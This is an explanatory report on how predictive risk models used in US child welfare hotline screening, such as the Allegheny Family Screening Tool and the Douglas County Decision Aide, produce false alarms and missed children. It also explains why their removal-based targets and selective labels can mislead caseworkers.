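# Predictive risk models in child welfare screening: how they err and how caseworkers can learn to spot the errors

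## What is a predictive risk model, and where is it used in child protection?

A predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses past records to estimate how likely a specified future event is for a child or family. Some child protection agencies in the United States run one at their hotlines. When somebody reports suspected abuse or neglect, the model uses existing government data on the household to produce a risk score, usually a number from 1 to 20. A worker then considers the score along with the caller's account in deciding whether the agency should investigate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) for this in August 2016. More than seven million children a year come to the attention of US agencies through such reports, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk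 Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026). Workers sort these reports with little time and partial information, and they may leave a child in danger or send an investigator to a family that has done nothing wrong.

### One referral, from the call to the return home

A report to the hotline is called a referral, and a single referral may concern several children. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services described its process in an April 2024 research summary. The caller gives the allegations and names the children and the alleged perpetrator. The screening unit checks these details with the caller and against official records, adds anyone else who lives in the household, and looks up the names in the county's Data Warehouse, which joins records from several public services. The call screener runs the AFST only after these steps.

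The next step is the screening decision. Staff can screen a referral in, which means sending it on for investigation or assessment, or screen it out, which means closing it without one. Pennsylvania law lets Allegheny County choose either option for referrals classed as general protective services, and the county designed the AFST for these referrals. The county's intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day. In Douglas County, Colorado, a group of caseworkers called a "RED team" (read, evaluate and direct) meets to review incoming referrals and make the screening decisions.

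After a screen-in, an investigator assesses whether maltreatment took place and whether the agency should open a case. If the agency opens one, the family may receive services while the children stay at home. If the danger looks too great for that, a judge may order removal, and the child goes into out-of-home placement with foster parents, with relatives or in residential care. When things go well, the last step is reunification, the return of the child to the parents.

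Agencies can use a risk score at nearly every one of these points. In its issue brief *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), the US Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that oversees child welfare funding, lists hotline screening, supervision of investigations, monitoring of in-home cases, quality reviews, staff assignments, recruitment of caregivers and the matching of children to caregivers. The list includes both existing and potential uses. Eiermann and colleagues also mention models that estimate the chance of reunification after a foster placement. Most agencies start at intake, according to the *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* from FREOPP, a think tank that argues for wider use of the models.

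Allegheny County also uses the AFST score only at intake. Investigators and later caseworkers never see it, so a wrong score can affect a family only by influencing the decision to investigate. In an agency that shows scores to the people who supervise investigations or choose placements, a wrong score could affect more of what happens to a family.

### How past referrals become a score

The Douglas County Decision Aide (DCDA) is a good model to examine because Eiermann and colleagues, who had no part in developing it, have published its specifications. The county developed it with the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, whose co-director also led the team that developed the AFST.

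Developers start with past referrals whose outcomes are on record. For the DCDA, these came from the Denver metropolitan area, excluding Douglas County itself, so the model's weights are based on data from neighbouring counties. For each child, the developers collect predictors, which are facts already in the databases. The DCDA has 460 predictors, drawn from the statewide child welfare information system and records of eligibility for public benefits. Unlike some other models, it does not use the parents' criminal justice records.

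The builders then choose a target, the event the model will predict. The DCDA's target is removal from home within 24 months of the referral. Removal is a recorded event that stands in for harm, and a later section covers how well it does so. Builders choose such targets partly for statistical reasons. As FREOPP explains, they usually pick outcomes that happen often enough to measure reliably, then test the model against rarer ones such as deaths and serious injuries.

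Once the predictors and target are chosen, a computer fits an equation that gives each predictor a weight. The DCDA uses lasso regression, which penalises the total size of the weights during fitting, so that many shrink to exactly zero and only the more useful predictors remain. The fitted weights are those that best reproduce the removals in the old records, subject to that penalty, so nobody decides in advance how much an earlier referral should count.

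When a new referral arrives, the software uses the child's records in the equation to calculate a predicted risk. The builders rank the predictions and divide them into twenty equal groups, numbered from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest). The worker sees the group number as the score, not the raw prediction.

A score is therefore a rank, and equal differences in score don't correspond to equal differences in risk. When Eiermann and colleagues collected their data, Douglas County children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, and children with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. The eight lowest of the twenty scores therefore differ in risk by less than five percentage points. Even among children with the highest score, about 65 in every 100 would not be removed within two years.

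The AFST's builders worked in much the same way, analysing nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 with 800 features of the administrative data available at screening. The first version predicted two events, a further referral and a removal. Later versions dropped the further referral because, according to the county, a high score on it could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. They predicted only whether a judge would order the child's removal within two years.

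### What the worker sees

A RED team with access to the DCDA sees a dial showing the child's score. Beside it, a chart shows the predicted placement rate at every score from 1 to 20, with the child's position marked. The chart lets a worker see that a score of 20 means roughly a one-in-three chance of placement rather than near-certainty.

AFST screeners see less. By the rules that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services set out in 2024, there are three possible displays:

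- **High-risk protocol.** The score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is younger than 16. The screener sees this label instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to screen in.
- **Low-risk protocol.** The score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7 years old. The screener sees this label, and the software sets the decision to screen out.
- **No protocol.** The referral meets neither rule. The screener gets the score, with no default decision attached.

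A referral with a score as low as 5 does not get the low-risk label if there is a toddler in the house, because the label also depends on the children's ages. Intake supervisors may override either default, and the county says they regularly do. County leaders have changed these rules over the years, drawing on comments from frontline staff and the county's own data analyses.

The latest version of the AFST that Allegheny County names in its 2024 summary is the third, V3, for which it shows scores from July 2019 onwards. The county Department of Human Services' current web page still describes the tool as supporting call screeners but gives no version number, so V3 may not be the version running in late 2026. The page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". In the technical description, however, the predicted event is removal, so a worker should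 read the two together.

### Checklists and models

Most US agencies don't use a predictive risk model. About two thirds of states use some version of Structured Decision Making (SDM), a family of forms that workers fill in, and most of the others have their own checklists. In a typical risk checklist, the worker answers questions about the family, each answer carries a preset number of points, and the total puts the family in a risk category. Other SDM forms guide the decision without relying mainly on a point total. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* describes that state's intake tool, which takes the worker through pre-screening, the allegations, a preliminary decision, any consultation and a final decision, and then does the same for how fast the agency must respond.

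Allegheny County objects that checklists have to be short, that many of the answers are subjective, that workers make mistakes filling them in, and that hardly anyone has tested them on the local population. ACF makes a similar case and says that the fixed questions and weights have minimal predictive accuracy. Both bodies promote predictive risk models, which is a reason to check their claims against the data.

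The county cites a comparison from California, where researchers at the University of Southern California built a trial model closely patterned on the AFST. They compared the 7% of children whom the model ranked highest with an equally large group whom the SDM family risk assessment rated very high. In the model's group, 74.9% of children went into foster care, compared with 50.3% in the SDM group. Investigators substantiated abuse allegations (found enough evidence to uphold them) for 33.0% of the model's group and 12.8% of the SDM group.

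Those gaps are large, but Emily Putnam-Hornstein, the first author of the comparison, also belonged to the team that developed the AFST. A model built like the AFST should also predict foster care well, because the AFST's developers fitted it to predict removal. The gap in substantiated abuse is harder to explain by the choice of target alone.

The two kinds of tool also use different information. A hotline checklist records what the caller says, while a model mostly uses what was already in the databases. An agency can use both. Douglas County, for example, added the DCDA to its existing SDM process. Allegheny County had neither before 2016. Its screeners had to read through the available records themselves, and the county reports that they screened in almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here presumably means the score the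 model would have given, so these figures measure disagreement with the model as much as error.

### When a prediction counts as wrong

A score such as 14 can be judged right or wrong only after an agency sets a cutoff and treats every child above it as high risk, as Allegheny County does at 18. A false positive is a child flagged as high risk for whom the predicted event does not happen, and a false negative is a child not flagged for whom it does.

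In a hypothetical example, an agency scores 1,000 children, and judges remove 100 of them within two years. The base rate, which is the share of all scored children who experience the predicted event, is 10%. The agency flags 150 children, including 60 of the 100 who are later removed. The other 90 flagged children are false positives, and the 40 removed children it did not flag are false negatives.

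Two fractions describe how well the flag has worked. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the agency flagged, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flags that turned out right, here 60 out of 150, or 40%. A worker looking at a flagged referral needs to know the precision, because it shows how many of the children who get this flag go on to be removed. In Douglas County, a flag for a score of 20 alone would have had a precision of about 35%. That figure is not enough to calculate the sensitivity, which also depends on the number of removals among children with scores of 19 and below.

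If the agency moves the line to flag more children, it will catch more of the true cases, but a larger share of the flags will usually be false alarms.

### Who uses the models in late 2026

FREOPP lists these places as using predictive risk models: Allegheny and Northampton counties in Pennsylvania; Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer counties in Colorado; Los Angeles County, where a 2021 pilot for investigation supervisors now covers the whole county; and Idaho, which has a statewide model for intake and for supervising investigations. The list comes from an advocate, but the Allegheny department named the same Colorado counties and Los Angeles in 2024. Sophia Fox-Sowell's StateScoop article *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* also describes only a handful of adopters. Eiermann and colleagues write that many counties now use such tools, including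 most major metropolitan areas, but few hotline models can be identified by name, so they may have a broader class of tools in mind.

Federal money is about to expand the use of predictive tools in child welfare. On 13 November 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14359, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (2025). It directs the Secretary of Health and Human Services to expand states' use of "predictive analytics and tools powered by artificial intelligence" to recruit and keep caregivers, match them with children, and direct federal funds to where they do the most good. These purposes do not include hotline screening.

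ACF has interpreted its task more broadly. Its 28 May press release, *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), presented the order as a general instruction to use such technology to improve outcomes for children and families. The funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), invited projects on hotline intake, flagging high-risk cases during investigations, placement matching and staff workloads. It offered ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 over three years. Only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply, which excluded the counties that have done most of the work so far. Applicants had to explain how they would recalibrate the model, how they would set and review risk thresholds, and how much room they would leave for overrides.

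ACF has awarded the grants to Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. OFA Peer TA, a federal technical assistance site, posted the list of ten recipients on 13 August 2026. StateScoop reports that ACF chose them from 21 applications and that each will receive roughly $600,000. The Indiana Department of Child Services has confirmed its grant in similar terms.

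Some recipients will use models to sort hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements, permanent homes or paperwork. The Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services plans to build its model in-house and give caseworkers information for decisions on intervention, placement and reunification. Those decisions come well after the hotline call, at stages where Allegheny County withholds the score. ACF expected the projects to start on 30 September 2026.

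## How many false alarms and missed children should a worker expect?

Even when a model is good, most of the children it flags for a rare event will never experience that event.

### Why rare events produce many false alarms

Suppose an agency scores 10,000 children, of whom 100 (1%) will later suffer serious harm. The model flags 80% of those 100 children, or 80, and 10% of the other 9,900, which makes 990 false alarms. Only about 7.5% of the 1,070 flagged children will suffer serious harm. The model misses the other 20 harmed children, who are among the 8,930 it does not flag.

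About one in thirteen of this model's flags is right, not the four in five a worker might expect on hearing that it finds 80% of seriously harmed children. The unharmed group is 99 times larger than the harmed group, so flagging a tenth of the unharmed children produces far more flags than flagging four fifths of the harmed ones. If the base rate of harm were 10% instead of 1%, the same model would produce 800 correct flags and 900 false alarms, and 47% of its flags would be right.

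The flag is still informative. In the first case, a flagged child is more than thirty times as likely to suffer harm as an unflagged one (7.5% against 0.2%), though more than nine in ten flagged children will not be harmed.

Hospital records from Allegheny County show the same pattern. The AFST's builders calculated scores for children referred between 2010 and 2016, before the tool went live, and matched them with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. *Using algorithms in child welfare*, a Child Welfare Monitor blog post sympathetic to the models, reports that the rate of hospital visits for abuse-related injuries was 2.0 per 100 children in the top 5% of scores, against 0.2 per 100 in the lower half. The rate was ten times as high in the top group, but about 98 in every 100 of those children had no such visit.

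Checklists produce false alarms too. In a California study by the developers of the SDM risk assessment, investigators substantiated maltreatment within the next 18 months in 22.9% of the families that the checklist rated very high risk. Nash (2017) cites the study in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics*, a memo from the head of Los Angeles County's Office of Child Protection to the county's Board of Supervisors. The memo also shows that the checklist missed children. Of the Los Angeles children who died after investigations between 2012 and 2016, 254 had a risk rating, and 112 of those were rated low or moderate.

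### Moving the threshold

The number of false alarms also depends on the agency's cutoff. The table adds two cutoffs to the example of 10,000 invented children. The strict cutoff flags 50% of the harmed children and 3% of the rest, while the loose one flags 95% and 30%.

| Cutoff | Children flagged | Harmed children found | Harmed children missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
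| Strict | 347 | 50 | 50 | 297 | 14.4% |
| Middle | 1,070 | 80 | 20 | 990 | 7.5% |
| Loose | 3,065 | 95 | 5 | 2,970 | 3.1% |

Moving from the strict cutoff to the middle one finds 30 more harmed children and adds 693 false alarms, about 23 for each additional child found. Moving from the middle cutoff to the loose one finds another 15 and adds 1,980 false alarms, or 132 for each additional child. The number of false alarms per child rises because harmed children with lower scores have records much like those of other children. Reducing both false alarms and missed children at once requires a better model or better data.

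Whether 132 false alarms are too many for each extra child found depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag triggers an investigation, 132 families are investigated because of false alarms for each extra child found. If it prompts a supervisor to read the file more carefully, the false alarms mostly take up staff time. An agency can use statistics to estimate how many false alarms to expect for each extra child found, but it has to decide how many it will accept.

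Allegheny County seems to have raised its threshold for the high-risk label. Child Welfare Monitor describes a rule that applied the label to scores of 17 and above, while the county's 2024 rules start at 18. If the twenty score groups are equal in size, the change cuts the share of children who get the label from 20% to 15%. This means fewer false alarms, but every child with a score of 17 who later enters foster care now counts as a miss.

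### What a top score means

A DCDA score of 20 is a rank, and the 35% chance of removal attached to it is less certain than it looks. The chart that Eiermann and colleagues reproduce shows predicted placement rates, so the 35% appears to be the model's estimate, not a rate observed by following Douglas County children for two years. The builders fitted the model to records from neighbouring counties, so the true rate in Douglas County could be higher or lower.

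The same rank can correspond to different removal rates in different counties. Los Angeles County uses a model that marks some investigations for closer supervision and, like the DCDA, predicts removal within 24 months. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) reports that 56.9% of children in the model's top tenth went into foster care in that time. Douglas County's rate was lower, at 35%, even though it covers a narrower group, the top twentieth. But Los Angeles scores only children whose referrals the hotline has already screened in, and 13.8% of them went into care. Douglas County scores children before that decision, when the group still includes many whose referrals the agency will close.

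A rank's meaning can also change over time. If judges in a county begin to remove far fewer children, a child ranked in the top 5% will be less likely to be removed than a child with the same rank was before.

### Illinois and the 90% scores

In Illinois, workers saw a score that looked like a probability but wasn't one. The state's Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) used Rapid Safety Feedback, a program from the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its for-profit partner Mindshare Technology. It scored children named in hotline allegations for their risk of serious harm over the next two years. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017), which drew on reporting by the Chicago Tribune, says the program gave 4,100 children a 90% or greater probability of death or injury. If those were true probabilities, we would expect at least 3,690 of these children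 to die or be injured within two years. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Annual Report 2018* (2018) records that some families came with a figure of 99% when the department referred them to private agencies.

Eckerd Connects replied that the scores measured how closely a child's case matched those of children who had died or suffered severe maltreatment, and had never been probabilities. The company said it had corrected the wording on the state's portal, which it admitted was confusing. A child's case can be a close match even when the child is unlikely to die, because in a large caseload many children will share the recorded features of the few who died, and nearly all of those children will live.

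Eckerd Connects defended the program by pointing out that the 4,100 cases were less than 3% of the more than 150,000 it had analysed over two years. The program therefore gave its highest scores to a small group, but the public statements do not include how many of that group came to harm, so we cannot calculate the program's precision from them.

The program also failed to predict the deaths of some children who had already been the subject of several abuse investigations. The department's director, Beverly Walker, told the Tribune that the program "didn't seem to be predicting much". She ended the $366,000 program in December 2017 (Associated Press, 2017). The model may not be solely at fault. Route Fifty attributes the failure to errors by both the vendor and the department, and Eckerd Connects says the department acknowledged multiple errors in the data it had supplied.

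The inspector general criticised the department for a different reason. Regardless of the ratings' statistical value, managers should have responded to a figure of 99% by asking whether the child was safe at home and whether the family needed more services.

### Why accuracy and the AUC say little about one child

Developers often summarize a model with a single number. Overall accuracy, the share of all children whom the model classifies correctly, is the easiest such number to misread. In the first invented example, the model correctly classifies 80 harmed children and 8,910 unharmed ones, so its accuracy is 89.9%. A model that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate because it would correctly classify all 9,900 unharmed children, but it would miss every child who came to harm.

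The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) avoids this problem. The curve plots the share of true cases flagged against the share of other children flagged, at every possible cutoff. If you pick at random one child who went into foster care and one who did not, the AUC is the probability that the model gave the first child the higher score, with ties counted as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The Los Angeles model's AUC is 0.830.

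A model classifies cases only once a cutoff is set, and the AUC involves no cutoff, so it can't be read as the share of cases classified correctly. Even the people who build the models can make this mistake. In a July 2026 addendum, *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) states that an AUC of 0.830 means the model "correctly classified outcomes in 83% of test cases". At the cutoff Los Angeles uses, the published figures imply an overall accuracy of about 87.6%, compared with 86.2% if the model had flagged no one.

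The AUC is useful for comparing two models on the same children. It is much less useful to a caseworker, who never has to choose between a child known to be heading for foster care and one known not to be. The worker has one family and needs to know what usually happens to children with this score. The AUC does not show this, partly because it does not depend on the base rate. The invented model has the same AUC whether 1% or 10% of the children come to harm, but the share of its flags that are correct rises from 7.5% to 47%.

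### One score for several siblings

The AFST calculates a separate score for each child on a referral, but a screener makes one decision about the whole referral. The original AFST therefore showed the screener only the highest of the children's scores. An average could hide one high-risk child among several low-risk siblings, but using the highest score also means that larger families get high scores more often.

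On a scale of 1 to 20, a cutoff at 18 flags the top 15% of children, so an only child has a 15% chance of being flagged. If the scores of three siblings were unrelated, the chance that none was flagged would be 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 61%, and the chance that at least one was flagged would be 39%. With five siblings, it would be 56%. The true figures are lower because siblings share parents, a household and much of their recorded history, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. For three siblings, the figure should be between 15% and 39%.

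Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues looked at 19 children in Los Angeles who died by homicide between 2016 and 2020 after an earlier investigation. Using each child's own highest score, the model would have flagged 10 of the 19 victims and 9.9% of the children who did not die. Using the highest score on any investigation that included the child, it would have flagged one more victim, but also 14.0% of the other children, or about four more in every 100.

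It is not clear whether Allegheny County still uses the highest score among the children in a referral. Its 2024 rules give one label to the whole referral, which is consistent with the old rule but doesn't confirm it. If the rule still holds, a 17-year-old's score of 19 could trigger the high-risk protocol in a home where the only other child is a toddler with a score of 6. A screener would be wrong to read that label as a description of the toddler's risk.

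### Project AURA and the English pilots

Before its current predictive model, Los Angeles County piloted another, called Project AURA. Its child welfare department worked with the software company SAS on the model, which scored the likelihood of a "tragic outcome" for children in contact with the department. The pilot finished in October 2014. Nash reported that AURA had correctly identified 171 children at the highest risk and had also given high scores to 3,829 children who were not at risk of such an outcome. This means 4.3% of its flags were right, or about one in 23.

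The county dropped the project. Nash warned that so many false positives could overwhelm the agency, and he objected that SAS kept secret how the model worked. According to an opinion piece in WitnessLA, SAS tested AURA only on past reports, so no family was investigated because of it.

The two published numbers are not enough to show that AURA was a bad model, though its record is often cited as proof. Nash did not give the number of children scored or the number of tragic outcomes that AURA failed to flag. If such outcomes were rare enough, 4.3% could be many times the base rate. The invented model at the start of this section finds four fifths of the harmed children, yet more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. The numbers do show that the county could not have acted on 4,000 flags as if each one marked a child in grave danger.

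In England, the models also failed to find the children at risk. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, worked with four local authorities to build models for eight outcomes. Each model predicted whether a case would escalate after a point where a social worker had to decide whether to intervene and how strongly (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021, *Machine learning in children's services*).

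Knowledge Hub's summary, *What Works for Children's Social Care (WWCSC) report* (2020), says that none of the models could do this accurately, and its title adds that they "miss children at risk". This negative result is easier to believe because the researchers' own organisation had helped to build the models. Michael Sanders, who led the organisation and co-wrote the study, said in Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds* that it was time for the sector "to stop and reflect". He put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that such models work.

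### The Los Angeles Risk Stratification Model

Los Angeles County started again in August 2021 with the Risk Stratification Model, first in its Belvedere, Lancaster and Santa Fe Springs offices. Its builders include leading members of the team behind the AFST. The model runs overnight on investigations that are already open. If an investigation scores in the top tenth and involves a child aged 10 or younger, staff see an "Enhanced Support" label but no numerical score. The label calls for closer supervision. The builders chose a tenth partly because supervisors could handle that many investigations.

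They tested the model on 69,403 records of children investigated in 2016 and 2017, which they had kept out of the fitting. For every 1,000 of these children, the published rates work out as follows:

- 138 went into foster care within 24 months.
- The model put about 99 in the top tenth. Of these, 56 went into care and 43 did not.
- The other 82 children who went into care were outside the top tenth.

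More than half the flags were correct, but the model missed about 59% of the children who went into care. Roughly 9% of unflagged children were placed. The flag sometimes came too late to prevent placement, because about a third of placements resulted from the investigation that the model was scoring. The rest followed a later referral.

This precision of 56.9% can't be compared directly with AURA's 4.3%, because the two models predict different outcomes. Foster care is common among investigated children, while the tragic outcomes AURA was meant to predict are rare. If the newer Risk Stratification Model were judged on homicides, most of its flags would also be false alarms. The test records alone cover more than 50,000 children, so flagging a tenth of them means thousands of flags, while there were ten victims among the flagged children in the homicide check.

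The county also claims that the label has made children safer. In *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety*, a September 2024 press release, Los Angeles County DCFS announced significant improvements in the three pilot offices between August 2021 and December 2023 and said it would adopt the tool permanently. According to the July 2026 addendum by Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, the rate of deaths and near-deaths was 23% lower after investigations with the label in the pilot offices than after equally high-scoring investigations elsewhere in the county.

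That result is encouraging, but there are reasons for caution. The Children's Data Network, the research group that led the model's development, also worked on the analysis. The county chose the pilot offices for reasons such as geography and their part in other pilot projects, not at random, so they may have differed from the other offices in ways that affect safety. The addendum reports a statistically significant difference but doesn't give the number of deaths and near-deaths behind it. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the label from that of the extra supervision. Flagged families in the pilot offices received more staff contacts on average, and closer supervision could have helped these children even if the model ranked them only moderately well.

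The county has since been extending the label to its other offices, and the last, West Los Angeles, is due to start in late summer 2026. Since July 2025, offices in Palmdale, Santa Clarita and Torrance have also used the model's low scores to pick out investigations that they might close early. In this use, missing a child at risk is a greater danger than raising a false alarm. An investigation qualifies only if it scores in the bottom half and meets further conditions, such as having no current allegation of physical or sexual abuse. In the first five months, 378 of 2,005 investigations qualified.

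Staff then read the caller's account and decide whether to go ahead with the investigation. All three offices told Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues that the model sometimes picked out neglect referrals that clearly needed investigating, judging by the caller's account. Typically, the model had given the family a low score because the database held little history on them.

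## Does the score predict harm to the child, or what the agency will do?

The DCDA and the later versions of the AFST predict removal from home within two years, but a hotline screener needs to know whether a child is in danger. Removal and danger often coincide, but not always, so a model can predict removal very well and still mislead a screener about danger.

### Why developers choose removal

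To fit a model, developers need thousands of old cases in which they can tell whether the event they want to predict happened. They have no such record for harm, because much abuse and neglect never reaches a hotline, a hospital or a court. According to Child Welfare Monitor, the AFST's developers said that they had no practical way to measure harm itself, and that deaths and near-deaths were too rare to build a model on.

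Deaths and near-deaths among young children are rare. In *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) followed 52,520 children born in Allegheny County between 2012 and 2015 to build a model for Hello Baby, a county programme that offers support to families with newborns. By the age of three, about 950 of the children (18 in every 1,000) had been removed from their homes, and 93 (fewer than 2 in every 1,000) had died or nearly died through violence, accident or maltreatment. If developers fitted an equation with hundreds of predictors to 93 events, many of its weights would reflect coincidence.

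New referrals are much more common than removals. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a hotline model in an unnamed western US county. Callers reported more than half of the referred children again within 720 days, while only about 2% entered care. But a new referral depends on whether a neighbour, teacher or doctor reports the family, and some families have far more people watching them than others.

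The Hello Baby developers prefer removal as the outcome to predict, partly because an allegation comes from the community and a substantiated finding comes from the agency, whereas a removal must also go through the courts. Court involvement is a safeguard, but a judge rules only on the cases the agency brings, largely on evidence its caseworkers have gathered.

### Removal without danger, and danger without removal

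In a hypothetical group of 1,000 referred children, 100 are in serious danger at home. Judges remove 100 children, but only 70 of them are in serious danger. A model that predicted removal perfectly would have an AUC of 1, but it would flag 30 children who were not in serious danger and miss 30 who were.

A family can be likely to lose a child for reasons other than danger. The parents may have nowhere to live, or no relative who could take the child for a few weeks. The county may have no treatment place to offer them, or an unusually cautious judge. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, argues in *The Devil is in the Details* that the AFST "predicts future agency actions", and that child welfare agencies often respond to poverty with punishment instead of support. If that is right, a high score partly measures how poor a family is and how the agency usually treats similar families.

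A child can also suffer harm without being removed from home. Nobody may report the abuse, or a grandparent may take the child in without going to court. A violent partner may move out after the first injury, which removes the reason for placement but doesn't undo the injury. The Hello Baby developers left children who died during the follow-up period out of the training data, because a child who has died is no longer at risk of removal. This is a reasonable statistical choice, but a child killed by a parent during that period could not influence the model's weights.

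### The legal question at the hotline

State laws define abuse and neglect as conduct that harms a child or creates a substantial risk of imminent harm. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the screening team must apply that test to the caller's report. The model leaves out the current referral by design and predicts an event up to two years away.

Suppose a teacher reports that a six-year-old has come to school with a belt mark, and the agency has never heard of the family. The allegation may well meet the legal test, but the child's score is likely to be low. Now suppose someone reports that a child from a family with eight earlier referrals has no winter coat. That child's score could be 19 even if the missing coat falls far short of the legal definition of neglect.

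Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that the model's predictions don't fully correspond to the legal standard, and that the score alone gives an agency no legal grounds to act. The admission is notable because Vaithianathan helped design the AFST. In partial defence, they argue that risk is central to the legal standard and that a removal follows a fuller investigation and a court's own legal test, so a model that predicts removal may indirectly capture some of what that standard covers. But this defence doesn't apply to the belt mark, because the model has no information about it.

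The mismatch is partly deliberate. According to Child Welfare Monitor, the AFST's designers wanted screeners to think more about future harm to the child and less about whether a referral meets the current definition of maltreatment. Allegheny County has some legal discretion to do this, because allegations of abuse or severe neglect are investigated whatever the score. Some of the county's screeners dislike the target for similar reasons, which a later section covers.

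### How past help hides risk

Old records show what happened after staff made their decisions. A screener needs to know what will happen if the agency does nothing, and the records don't show that for families the agency helped.

In a hypothetical group of 100 families with one child each, 40 of the children would come to harm if the agency left them alone. In the past, the hotline sent every such family for investigation, and the services that followed halved the risk, so the records show 20 harmed children. A model fitted to these records gives similar families a risk of 20%. If the agency treats that as low and starts screening them out, they no longer receive the services, and 40 of every 100 children come to harm instead of 20.

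The model can also rank families in the wrong order. Suppose another 100 families face a 30% risk if left alone, and the hotline has always screened them out. Their records show 30 harmed children, so the model ranks them above the families whose true risk is 40%. An agency that can investigate only 100 families and follows the model will help the lower-risk group. If services halve the risk for either group, 55 children will be harmed (15 in the group it helps and 40 in the other). If the agency had kept helping the original families, 50 would have been harmed (20 and 30).

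If the developers tested this model on old cases they had not used to fit it, it would pass, because staff helped the same kinds of families in those cases too. The error would appear only once the agency changed its decisions in response to the scores.

Past help also distorts the count of false positives. If an agency flags a child and sends help that prevents the harm, an evaluator who looks only at outcomes will record a false positive. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) compares this to predicting which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. If the school tutors those pupils and they pass, the prediction was still correct. Some of the false positives in any evaluation of a child welfare model may therefore be children whom the agency protected.

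### Why the error can reverse when the target is removal

In those examples, the records captured harm whether or not the agency investigated, but removal normally follows an investigation. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, meaning that an outcome is recorded only when an earlier decision allowed someone to see it. A lender has the same problem because it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

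In a hypothetical example, 100 families have earlier referrals and 100 are new to the agency, and the children in all 200 families are in equal danger. If the agency investigated every family, judges would remove 20 children from each group. Instead, its screeners investigate 90 of the known families and 30 of the new ones. With one removal for every five investigations, the records show 18 removals among the known families and 6 among the new ones. A model fitted to these records would rate the known families' risk three times as high, although the danger is the same.

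When a model is trained to predict removal, a past investigation can make a family look more dangerous than it is, because an investigation makes removal possible. The services that follow can make the family look safer, because they may make removal unnecessary. Both effects can occur in the same county, and removal records alone don't show which is larger for a given kind of family.

Two features of real models reduce the distortion. A follow-up period of two years gives a screened-out family time to return through another referral, so some of the missing removals do eventually enter the records. And the Los Angeles model scores only investigations that are already open, so every child in its data had at least one investigation. (The records on children sent home from care have a similar gap, which the section on placement and reunification takes up.)

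The ACLU adds that the score can influence the outcome it predicts. A high score makes an investigation more likely, the investigation makes a removal more likely, and the removal then counts as evidence that the score was right. If developers refit the model on these cases, the next version will repeat the pattern. This feedback is very unlikely to have affected the AFST versions built on referrals from 2010 to 2014, before the tool was in use, but the risk is greater for any version fitted to later referrals.

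### Estimating the risk if nobody investigates

Coston and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County hotline to try to correct for past intervention. They had over 1,000 features for each call, including the type of allegation, the worker's ratings of risk and danger, and county records on everyone named.

The researchers had to give up removal as the outcome because removals are recorded only for investigated cases, so they couldn't use it to measure what happens to a family that nobody investigates. They predicted a new referral within six months instead, since anyone can report a family again whether or not the agency investigated the first time.

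They then built two models. The standard one used all the calls. The other, which they call counterfactual, used only the calls the hotline had screened out, so it estimated the chance of a new referral if the agency did not investigate.

To test the models fairly, they also needed to estimate what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation. For each call, let *s* be the counterfactual model's predicted risk and *p* the estimated probability that screeners would send such a call for investigation. Let *Y* be 1 if a new referral followed and 0 if it did not. The researchers gave each call this value:

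- For a screened-in call, *s*.
- For a screened-out call, *s* + (*Y* − *s*) / (1 − *p*).

The average of these values estimates the share of families that would have had a new referral if the agency had investigated none of them. Dividing by 1 − *p* gives more weight to screened-out calls of the kinds that screeners usually investigate. If screeners investigate 75% of calls of one kind, each one they screen out represents four calls, so any error in its prediction counts four times. The value for a single call can be impossible as a probability (for a call of this kind with *s* at 0.3 and a new referral, it is 3.1), but only the averages matter. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because the average is right if either the model of risk or the model of screening decisions is right.

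The researchers first tried the method on 100,000 artificial cases whose true outcomes they knew. Without treatment, 40% of these cases would have had a bad outcome, but treatment was so effective that only 17% did. The standard model did better on the usual test, which compares predictions with what actually happened, but the counterfactual model did better when predictions were compared with what would have happened without treatment. The doubly robust estimates came closest to these true untreated outcomes.

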